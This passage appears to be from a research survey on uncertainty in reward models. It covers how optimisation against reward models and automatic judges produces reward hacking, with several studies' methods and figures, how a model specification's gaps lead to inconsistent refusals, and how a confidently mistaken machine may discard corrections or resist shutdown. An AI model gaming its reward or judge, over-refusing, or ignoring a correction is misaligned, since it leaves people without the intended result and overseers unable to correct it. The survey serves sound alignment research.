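| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

People confirmed most of the errors, though with only 50 samples for each method. Llama 405B's figure of 24% was much lower than the human figure for the same responses. Bukharin and colleagues warn that such responses can also fool a language model judge. Automatic confirmation is therefore least trustworthy when the judge resembles the reward model under test.

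Each target model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron to text without punctuation. An engineer might not have thought to test for any of these. The responses that exposed one Nemotron model didn't work on the other, which helps explain why comparing reward models could reveal these weaknesses.

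In a separate experiment, the researchers used a large reward model as the intended reward and trained two smaller ones to imitate it. The correlation between the uncertainty and the intended reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses, so the uncertainty was almost useless for telling good responses from bad. The correlation was −0.70 on responses from the search, where uncertainty was much higher.

Besides looking for disagreement, the search gave a low score from the comparison model much more weight than a high score from the target. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two scores equal weight, the share of responses that were bad by a strict standard fell from 93% to 16%. One likely reason is that two reward models can both rate a response highly and disagree only about how highly. When the researchers dropped the requirement that the target score the response above average, the share fell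 to zero. Disagreement is most useful here when one of the reward models rates the response as bad.

At this point, He and Dragan would show the edge case to the designer. Bukharin and colleagues instead pair each response from the search with an ordinary response that the target rates fairly well, label the ordinary one as better without asking the designer, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. This requires no human labour, but if the human verdicts on the 340-billion-weight target are a guide, up to a fifth of the labels could be doubtful. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

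After two rounds of searching and retraining, the search no longer succeeded. A language model trained with the resulting reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. Its best performance was only slightly better in the experiment with a known intended reward, and accuracy on the standard benchmark rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The main benefit is therefore that training can run longer before reward hacking sets in, which matters because developers can't always tell when to stop. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training, and it will miss any response that both reward models overrate.

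### Penalising uncertain responses

A developer can also use the uncertainty without asking anyone or retraining anything. The simplest setting is *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes $N$ responses and a program returns the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger $N$ gives more chances to find an excellent response, but also to find one that the reward model overrates. When $N$ is large enough, the second effect often dominates and the chosen responses get worse.

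A cautious program ranks the responses by the lower end of the interval, $r - c\,u$. With $c = 1$, a response with a score of 3 and an uncertainty of 2 has a value of 1, so it ranks below a response with a score of 2.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, which has a value of 2. Coste, Anwar and colleagues used the spread of an ensemble in this way in 2023. Bukharin and colleagues summarise the ensemble research of that period, including work by Eisenstein and colleagues, as showing that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. The correlation of −0.05 that Bukharin and colleagues found on ordinary responses suggests one reason, which is that subtracting small disagreements mostly adds noise to the ranking if they are unrelated to quality.

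*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on typical responses. The network predicts well on similar responses and badly on unusual ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar a response is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score.

The tests used a language model with three billion weights and problems with known answers. The small network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but was also tested on harder mathematics problems and a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

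| Test | Score only, best $N$ | Score only, $N = 512$ | Score minus penalty, $N = 512$ | Penalty only, $N = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage from a large $N$ and did better than the score alone had done at any $N$. On the other two tests, the program did best when it ignored the reward model's score and returned the most familiar-looking response. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model was unreliable on these harder problems. The finding supports caution, but a developer would have been better off without this reward model on these problems, and couldn't have learned that from the penalty alone.

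Part of the improvement may come from formatting. The instructions asked for the final answer in a particular format, and typical responses follow it, so the penalty favours responses that do. Out of 1,000 responses to one problem, the one the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another problem, a short correct answer in the right format rose from 976th place to first.

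The penalty measures how unusual a response is, not how much plausible rewards disagree about it. In this respect it is closer to keeping an agent near a baseline than to planning with a reward posterior. A correct but very original proof would presumably get a high penalty, just as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The penalty still depends on what the reward model has learned. When Yu and colleagues had the small network predict the output of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at $N = 512$ never exceeded 74.9%. A more powerful predictor also gave somewhat worse results, because it predicted even unusual responses well and so stopped marking them as unusual.

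Penalties can also apply during the language model's training. In GRPO, a popular method, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt. Training then reinforces each response according to its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Pan and colleagues give an example with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A rambling response gets an unreasonably high score of 20, which raises the average to 9. A good response with a score of 8 is below average, so training slightly discourages it and strongly encourages the rambling one.

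Their remedy multiplies each response's influence by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + n_i^2}$$

where $s^2$ estimates how much the true quality varies within the group, and $n_i^2$ is the uncertainty about response $i$, calculated from the width of its range. If $s^2$ is 4, a response with an uncertainty of 1 keeps 80% of its influence, and one with an uncertainty of 36 keeps 10%. This would solve the problem in the example if the rambling response had a wide range. But nothing guarantees that it would, since a reward model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar response.

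Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report only how well it predicts ratings on existing data and leave broader tests of training a language model to future work. *RewardUQ* has the same limitation, which was a deliberate choice to study the uncertainty separately. Yu and colleagues' results are therefore the most direct recent evidence that caution helps, and they concern choosing among finished responses to problems with a single right answer.

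### Inferring what a trained model was rewarded for

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates which reward would explain a trained language model's behaviour, whereas the methods discussed so far use people's judgements to estimate what people want. An auditor could use this estimate to check whether training had instilled the objective the developer intended.

Bou and colleagues first trained language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The original and trained versions of each model then completed the same prompts, with about 20 tokens (word fragments) per completion. The auditing method treats the trained version's completion as the preferred one in each pair and infers a reward that is linear in a fixed embedding. It starts from a Gaussian prior centred on zero and processes the pairs in five rounds, using each round's posterior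 as the next round's prior.

Since the exact posterior has no simple formula even for a linear reward, the method approximates it with a separate Gaussian for each weight. This approximation can hide the kind of ambiguity an auditor is looking for. For Alice's two sensors, an exact posterior would show that the sum of the two weights is known but not how it is divided between them. Separate Gaussians can't represent that, and the usual way of fitting them would make both weights look well determined.

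The inferred reward picked the trained version's completion in about 75% of pairs for a model with one billion weights, and in 77% for one with eight billion. In a similar test where the objective was helpfulness, it did so in about 73%. Five rounds made the posterior far narrower than a single round did, but accuracy on pairs stayed about the same. Bou and colleagues regard the narrowing as progress in resolving ambiguity. It may be, but only if it comes from additional evidence rather than from the approximation, because splitting the same evidence into rounds makes no difference under exact Bayesian updating.

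A more practical test was whether the posterior could be used to detect irrelevant keywords that the researchers had planted in some prompts. They scored three signals by the probability that a randomly chosen completion of a prompt with a keyword gets a higher value than a completion of a prompt without one. Guessing would score 0.5, while the toxicity classifier's output scored 0.55 to 0.58, the average inferred reward 0.63 to 0.71, and the variance of the inferred reward 0.86 to 0.88. In this test, the variance provided useful information that a single best estimate of the reward would have left out.

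The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. A high correlation is to be expected, because with a linear reward and separate Gaussians the variance is a weighted sum of the squared features, so it grows almost automatically as a text becomes less typical. Like Yu and colleagues' penalty, the variance detects unfamiliar text, whether or not the best response to that text differs between plausible rewards.

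Finally, the researchers used the average inferred reward to train the original language model again. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real classifier. The first-round result shows what can go wrong when a developer optimises an average while the reward is still ambiguous. The program had no safeguard to prevent this.

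All the models in the study were small, and the researchers knew the objective because they had chosen it. An auditor of a commercial model would be looking for an unknown objective, which might not be linear in any available embedding. If the real objective lies outside the hypothesis space, more evidence can narrow the posterior without bringing it closer to the truth.

### Disagreement about rules written in words

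Developers also describe what they want in ordinary language, in documents called model specifications. The stress test by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, used disagreement among twelve models to look for gaps in OpenAI's specification.

The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found in the responses of Anthropic's Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write a request for each pair that sets the two values against each other. The models also wrote two variants of each request in which the user clearly leans towards one side. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

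To measure disagreement, the researchers had a language model write a scale for each value, from 0 for a response that strongly opposes it to 6 for one that strongly favours it. They placed all twelve models' responses on both scales and took the larger of the two standard deviations. They counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which guarantees that at least two responses are three or more steps apart. Most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

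Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether the responses of five OpenAI models complied with the specification. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

| Requests | All five responses pass | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests from the full set | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

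"Fail" here includes responses whose compliance the judges found ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues argue that the last column is the most revealing. If the rules are clear and five models respond in quite different ways, at least one response should be acceptable. When all five fail, the rules may conflict. In one case, a user requested information that could be useful for research but might also cause harm. Giving it broke the safety rules, but refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions.

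Other disagreements revealed gaps in the specification. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed all of these responses, so the rules gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

The judges also disagreed about what the specification requires. When a request asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, one judge found the result acceptable because everything in it was true, while another objected that leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. The specification requires factual accuracy but doesn't settle whether an omission can violate it. Overall agreement between the judges was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the requests with the highest disagreement, all five responses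 failed in 9.7% of cases under majority rule, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail a response. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on how one reads the specification, which is part of what the study set out to show.

A model trained on a specification is fairly similar to a reward function sampled from a posterior, because the model is in part one interpretation of the specification's text, just as the sampled function is one interpretation of a proxy reward.

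A split of eleven to one among the twelve models doesn't mean the majority's reading has a 92% probability, because nobody chose or weighted the models by how well they explain the evidence. Seven of them came from companies other than OpenAI, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how to read OpenAI's rules. Even models from one company can differ for reasons unrelated to the wording of the rules. Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to it, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which had no such filter, answered.

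Agreement is also hard to interpret. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so a search for disagreement would have missed this case. Zhang and colleagues consider the refusal a violation, because the specification tells models to present any point of view on request and includes a similar example about a tobacco company.

The twelve models also cannot be updated the way a posterior can. If OpenAI explained what it meant by "factual accuracy", Bayes' rule would immediately lower the posterior probability of some readings. The models would respond as before until somebody retrained them or included the explanation in their prompts.

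## Errors that reward uncertainty does not reveal

A reward posterior can show disagreement only among the rewards it contains, and how fast it narrows depends on assumptions about how the designer makes mistakes. If those assumptions are wrong, the posterior can narrow around a reward the designer would reject. The rewards that remain plausible then agree in situations where they are wrong, so none of the ambiguity scores will flag them.

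### When the intended reward is not among the candidates

Mindermann and colleagues produced this failure on purpose. They gave a simulated designer a reward in which features interact, as when an overnight leg is worse on a flight that also has a layover, but inferred the reward as if it were linear. The entropy of the posterior became low, but regret in new environments remained high. The inference modeled the designer's errors correctly, so the false confidence came entirely from limiting the candidates to linear rewards.

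A variant of Alice's problem shows why more evidence may not help. Suppose Rob's tyres survive one cell of lava but melt on the second, so Alice values a single cell at −1 and two cells together at −20. Rob assumes that every lava cell is worth the same amount, either −1 or −10, and starts with even odds. It asks whether she prefers one cell of lava or three of dirt, and she picks the lava. With $\beta = 1$, her answer favours −1 by 967 to one, and every similar answer multiplies the odds by 967 again. After the first answer, Rob will cross two cells of lava to avoid nine of dirt in situation B. It calculates an expected regret of 0.01 points, but the actual regret is 11.

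More varied questions don't solve the problem either. Suppose Rob also asks about B, where Alice picks the dirt, and keeps alternating between the two questions. Under each candidate, one of her answers is expected and the other is a mistake with a probability of about 1 in 1,100. The value −10 fits its expected answer slightly better than the other candidate fits its own, so each pair of answers multiplies the odds of −10 by 1.135. After 50 pairs, the odds favor −10 by about 570 to one, although it predicts half of Alice's answers badly. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, so nearly all the probability eventually goes to the least bad one.

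The machine's own choices can add to this. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a firm with two models of demand. The firm repeatedly draws one from its posterior and sets the price that model recommends. Suppose both models are wrong, but each predicts sales better at its own recommended price. Sales at that price then support the model that recommended it, and the firm settles permanently on one pricing rule, possibly the worse one. A robot that learns mostly in places its current reward leads it to could get stuck in a similar way.

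Missing features are an extreme case, since a robot with no feature that responds to lava can't be uncertain about lava. Mindermann and colleagues hoped to learn about features absent from training by choosing better training environments, but this would help only if the robot could represent those features. Merker and colleagues' detector for neglected features has the same limit, since it checks only features on the robot's list.

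### Testing whether any candidate explains the person

In the alternating example, Rob could notice that both candidates explain Alice badly. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this into a test by inferring $\beta$ along with the weights:

$$P(w,\beta \mid \xi) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\phi(\xi))}{\int \exp(\beta\,w^\top\phi(\xi'))\,d\xi'}\,P(w,\beta)$$

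If a candidate explains the person's trajectory $\xi$ well, the posterior favours that candidate with a high $\beta$. If no candidate does, the posterior favours a low $\beta$ for all of them. Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector so that values of $\beta$ can be compared. In Alice's case, where dirt is fixed at −1, the best-fitting $\beta$ is about 0.05 if lava is worth −10 and zero if it is worth −1. Either way, Alice seems to be answering almost at random, which should make Rob suspect that something is missing.

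To test this, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the task was to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right candidate with a high $\beta$ from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's body, which the robot had no feature for, the posterior spread over all the candidates at the lowest values of $\beta$.

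The test failed when the person was in a different position. Some routes that avoided the person's body then also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Alice's answers about single cells of lava have the same effect, because a wrong candidate reward function fits them perfectly. Other people took a direct route past the laptop, and including their demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. More evidence helps here if it varies enough to break the correlation.

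False alarms also occurred. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, while the robot's feature favoured dropping to table height at once. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. The robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the preference clearly. A low $\beta$ can result from a missing feature, a clumsy demonstration or a feature that doesn't match how people think. Bobu and colleagues expect richer hypothesis spaces to make detection harder, because some candidate will nearly always fit a single demonstration.

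They had introduced the idea in 2018 for physical corrections, where a person pushes the robot's arm as it moves. The robot compares the push with the smallest one that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. If it knows only about height above the table and somebody twists the cup upright, the push is larger than the change in height required, so the robot learns little from it. In a study with another 12 people, this lowered regret when the corrections concerned an unknown feature and made no significant difference when they concerned a known one. The method keeps the robot from drawing a false conclusion about height above the table, but it doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

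### When the designer's mistakes are systematic

Even with the right candidates, the exponential error model assumes that mistakes are independent, so a mistake that Alice keeps repeating looks like a preference. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person in a grid who looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward, missing a better one farther away. A program that models the person as noisy but far-sighted infers that the near reward is not much worse than the far one. In simulations, using the wrong model of the person did much more harm than the person's irrationality. The irrationality sometimes helped when the program's model accounted for it.

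Nobody has an exact model of how people choose, so it matters how much error a slightly wrong model causes in the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. They prove that if a program is even slightly wrong about a person's discount factor or about how actions affect the world, the reward it infers can be at least 0.5 away from the intended one, which they regard as a very large error.

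Some parts of a reward function cancel only at one exact discount factor. For example, a square might give 900 points on entry and take away 1,000 on leaving one step later. Somebody who values the next step's points at 90% is indifferent to this, because the loss is also worth 900. At 91%, the loss is worth 910, so the square is worth 10 points less than at 90%. Multiplying both rewards by a thousand makes the difference 10,000 points. An observer who assumes 90% can't detect these terms in a person's behaviour, but a person who uses 91% may act on them.

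A related theorem covers small errors in the behaviour itself. In any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the exponential one, almost opposite rewards can lead to almost identical behaviour. For example, someone who very slightly prefers grass and someone who very slightly prefers dirt both choose nearly at random, so a tiny error can turn one person's behaviour into the other's.

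These worst cases rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that large errors are common. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards might exclude the troublesome ones, as long as the intended reward remains a candidate. They also find that a wrong $\beta$ does no harm in their setting, where the program has the person's complete policy, because it only rescales the inferred reward. When the program has only a few answers, a wrong $\beta$ still makes the posterior too narrow or too wide, as in the grass example.

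Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too can construct a small bias that causes a huge error, but the bias has to affect precisely the actions in the dataset. Under a smoothness condition, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat w - w^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{actual behaviour}\,\|\,\text{assumed behaviour})\right]$$

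where $\hat w$ is the inferred reward, $w^*$ the intended one, and $c$ measures how sharply behaviour depends on the reward. Improving the model of the person therefore tightens the bound on the error. Roughly, the condition means that increasing the reward for chocolate never makes a person switch from chocolate to vanilla. It fails in some simple navigation problems, but many natural biases satisfied it. In grid worlds and a lunar-lander game, including tests with real people's demonstrations, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

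The bound on the error in the reward weights is less reassuring for someone looking for edge cases. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 differ only slightly, but they rank behaviour in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the weights because they can't bound regret without knowing where the machine will operate, and some environments amplify small errors. Someone looking for edge cases is trying to find those environments, and may miss them when using a posterior centred on slightly wrong weights.

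One remedy is to combine kinds of evidence that are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. In the grid-world experiments of *MAVRL* (2026), inferring a reward jointly from several kinds of feedback compensated for corruption in most of them. Another remedy is to allow for bias in the error model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this by giving each question its own $\beta$. Its training data contained three biased responses and one unbiased response to each question, and reward models with a fixed $\beta$ learned to reproduce the biased majority. They were right about 1.7% of the time on one dataset and 9–10% on another, compared with 67.6% and 49.2% for models with a separate $\beta$ for each question.

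Simulated designers usually have only the biases that researchers program in, so simulations can easily miss this problem. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 for learning rewards from preferences had been tried on anyone but their authors.

### Errors that all reward models share

An ensemble of reward models avoids some of these assumptions, but its members usually learn from the same data. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much this matters, following up Gleave and Irving's suspicion that members with the same pre-trained model are too alike. They pre-trained five language models at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each. On ordinary test data, the accuracy of the 25 reward models for a given task and size varied by only about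 a percentage point. But when one reward model picked the best of many responses, the others rated its picks lower than it did, especially if they came from a different pre-training run.

Ensembles whose members had different pre-training worked best. For summaries of Reddit posts, picking the response with the highest average score beat the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pre-training and 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so these figures may be too high.

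All members of the ensemble shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on the ensemble's score, the share of answers in list format rose to about half, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with no figures can't get one wrong. The researchers explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well where good and bad responses are hard to tell apart, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction.

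Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can and can't detect. Suppose $J$ judges, which may be reward models or language models, score a response of true quality $q$. Judge $j$ gives it $q + e_j$, where the errors average zero, each has variance $s$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the average error $\bar e$ is then

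$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[Js + J(J-1)\rho s\right] = s\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Disagreement $D$ is the average squared distance between a judge's score and the average score. The true quality $q$ cancels out of that distance, so $D$ depends only on the errors, and the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j e_j^2 = \bar e^{\,2} + D$$

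The left side has an expected value of $s$. The expected disagreement is therefore whatever remains after subtracting the variance of the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = s - \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = s\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

This assumes that the judges use a common scale and that none is consistently more generous than the others on a given prompt. For five judges with $s = 1$, the results are:

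| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

When the judges' errors are independent, the judges disagree a lot and their average is reliable. When the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the judges mostly agree, but their average is hardly better than one judge, because adding more judges can't reduce its error variance below 0.8 times that of a single judge. Disagreement can still reveal mistakes that only one judge makes, which is how Bukharin and colleagues found responses that a particular reward model overrated.

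Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose all five judges give a response 8 out of 10. It may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all of them overrate it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic based on them is too. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases, such as a person's careful assessment or a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right.

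An outside check that makes mistakes of its own creates a new problem, because noise in the check looks like an error that all the judges share. If the variance of the average error is really 0.84 and the check has a noise variance of 0.5, the estimate comes out at 1.34, while disagreement is unchanged. Afrin and Shihab's solution is to use two checks with independent noise, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, measure the average error against each, and multiply the results:

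$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar e - \eta_1)(\bar e - \eta_2)\right] = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$$

The noise terms average out as long as they are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. In a simulation where the variance was 0.625, this estimate was within 0.002 of that value at every noise level.

Reliable checks on a reward model were hard to find. Two learned judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. In one experiment, four reward models provided about as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

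Afrin and Shihab then tried every combination of five judges on mathematics problems, using 32 responses per problem from a small language model. All five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge did, and they overrated the chosen responses less. But in the final test, the responses included a correct answer for 36.7% of the problems, and selecting by the five judges' average score found one for only 10%. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly improved on the plain average. The researchers also calculated a guaranteed limit on the error from 80 pairs of responses, but it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise limit would take about 100,000 pairs, even for problems whose answers a program can check.

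### Why good calibration can disappear under optimisation

A small average error can still do harm, because optimisation doesn't sample responses at random. If a program draws $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, Afrin and Shihab show that the score exceeds the true quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\ln K}$$

on average, ignoring any constant bias and assuming that large errors are about as rare as in a bell curve. For the five judges in the table and 32 responses, the limit is 1.18 points with independent errors and 2.41 points with a correlation of 0.8. It rises slowly as $K$ grows, but it keeps rising.

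Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with only five possible outputs, small enough to calculate exactly:

| Output | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The score looks very accurate on ordinary outputs. Its average is 0.30, compared with a true average of 0.31, and the typical error is about 0.05. Output e has by far the largest error, but it appears only once in 200 samples, so it barely affects these figures. The next table shows what happens when a program keeps the highest-scoring of several samples.

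| Samples | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight samples, the program mostly finds c, and the true quality more than doubles. With a thousand, it almost always finds e. The score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the score would see steady progress.

Keeping the machine close to its usual behaviour prevents this only if the errors are far from that behaviour. In a second version, Wahi gives the common but worthless output a score of 0.90. Selecting by score then makes the results worse from the start, and a method that can change the probabilities only slightly can also make them worse.

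Wahi also describes a production system in which a program revised a language model's instructions to get better ratings from an automatic judge. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge favoured. The model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Checking a reward model on held-out examples therefore isn't enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, argues that the model has to be reliable on the responses that optimisation will produce. A developer can have people judge new samples from the optimised model, or keep a set of test problems hidden from the optimiser. Wahi also recommends including test items whose official answers are deliberately wrong. If a model gives one of these answers, somebody should investigate whether it gained access to the answer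 key, although the match could also be a coincidence.

### When the machine stops asking

A person could still correct a wrong reward if the machine accepted the correction. The *off-switch game*, a model by Hadfield-Menell and others, gives a reason it might. A machine that is unsure of the intended reward, and believes the person would stop it only for a good reason, can expect to do better by leaving the decision to the person. In situation B, an error-free answer from Alice was worth 3.67 points to Rob.

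The objection is that a machine's reason to defer to humans disappears as its posterior over reward functions narrows. An Arbital article cited in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that an error in the designer's set of possible rewards can also remove a machine's incentive to obey a shutdown instruction.

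In the example of Rob with the fragile tyres, the odds in favour of −1 are about $10^{30}$ to one after ten answers about single cells of lava, so asking about B has almost no expected value. If Alice objects anyway, her objection lowers the odds by a factor of only about 1,100, so Rob concludes that she made a mistake and drives on. Deferring to her would matter little if the posterior were right, but here it is wrong, and Alice is the only one who can tell.

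One reply is that the machine should stay uncertain enough to keep listening to people. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) calculates how much uncertainty the machine needs before it prefers to ask a person. In games with two actions, that amount rises almost linearly as the machine believes the person to be less rational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the machine must also have no other source of the same information. If it has one, it may do better to disable the switch and use that source instead.

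Inferring $\beta$ would help only if Rob responded appropriately to a low value. A low $\beta$ implies that Rob doesn't understand Alice, but also that her instructions contain little information. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask for clarification, while one that receives occasional corrections could discard those it can't explain. Discarding a correction is sensible if somebody bumped into the robot's arm, but if Alice is trying to stop Rob, it is the dangerous behaviour described in the objection.

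Other researchers try to make obedience independent of uncertainty about the reward. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that puts the requirements for accepting correction ahead of the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh them. Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between longer and shorter trajectories, which would give it no reason to resist being switched off. *The Veto Variable* also mentions Christiano's suggestion of rewarding deference during training, and earlier work by Soares and colleagues that left open how to build an agent that stays indifferent to correction. If any of these designs worked, Alice would still be able to stop Rob, but she would have to notice the mistake herself because Rob's posterior does not reveal it.
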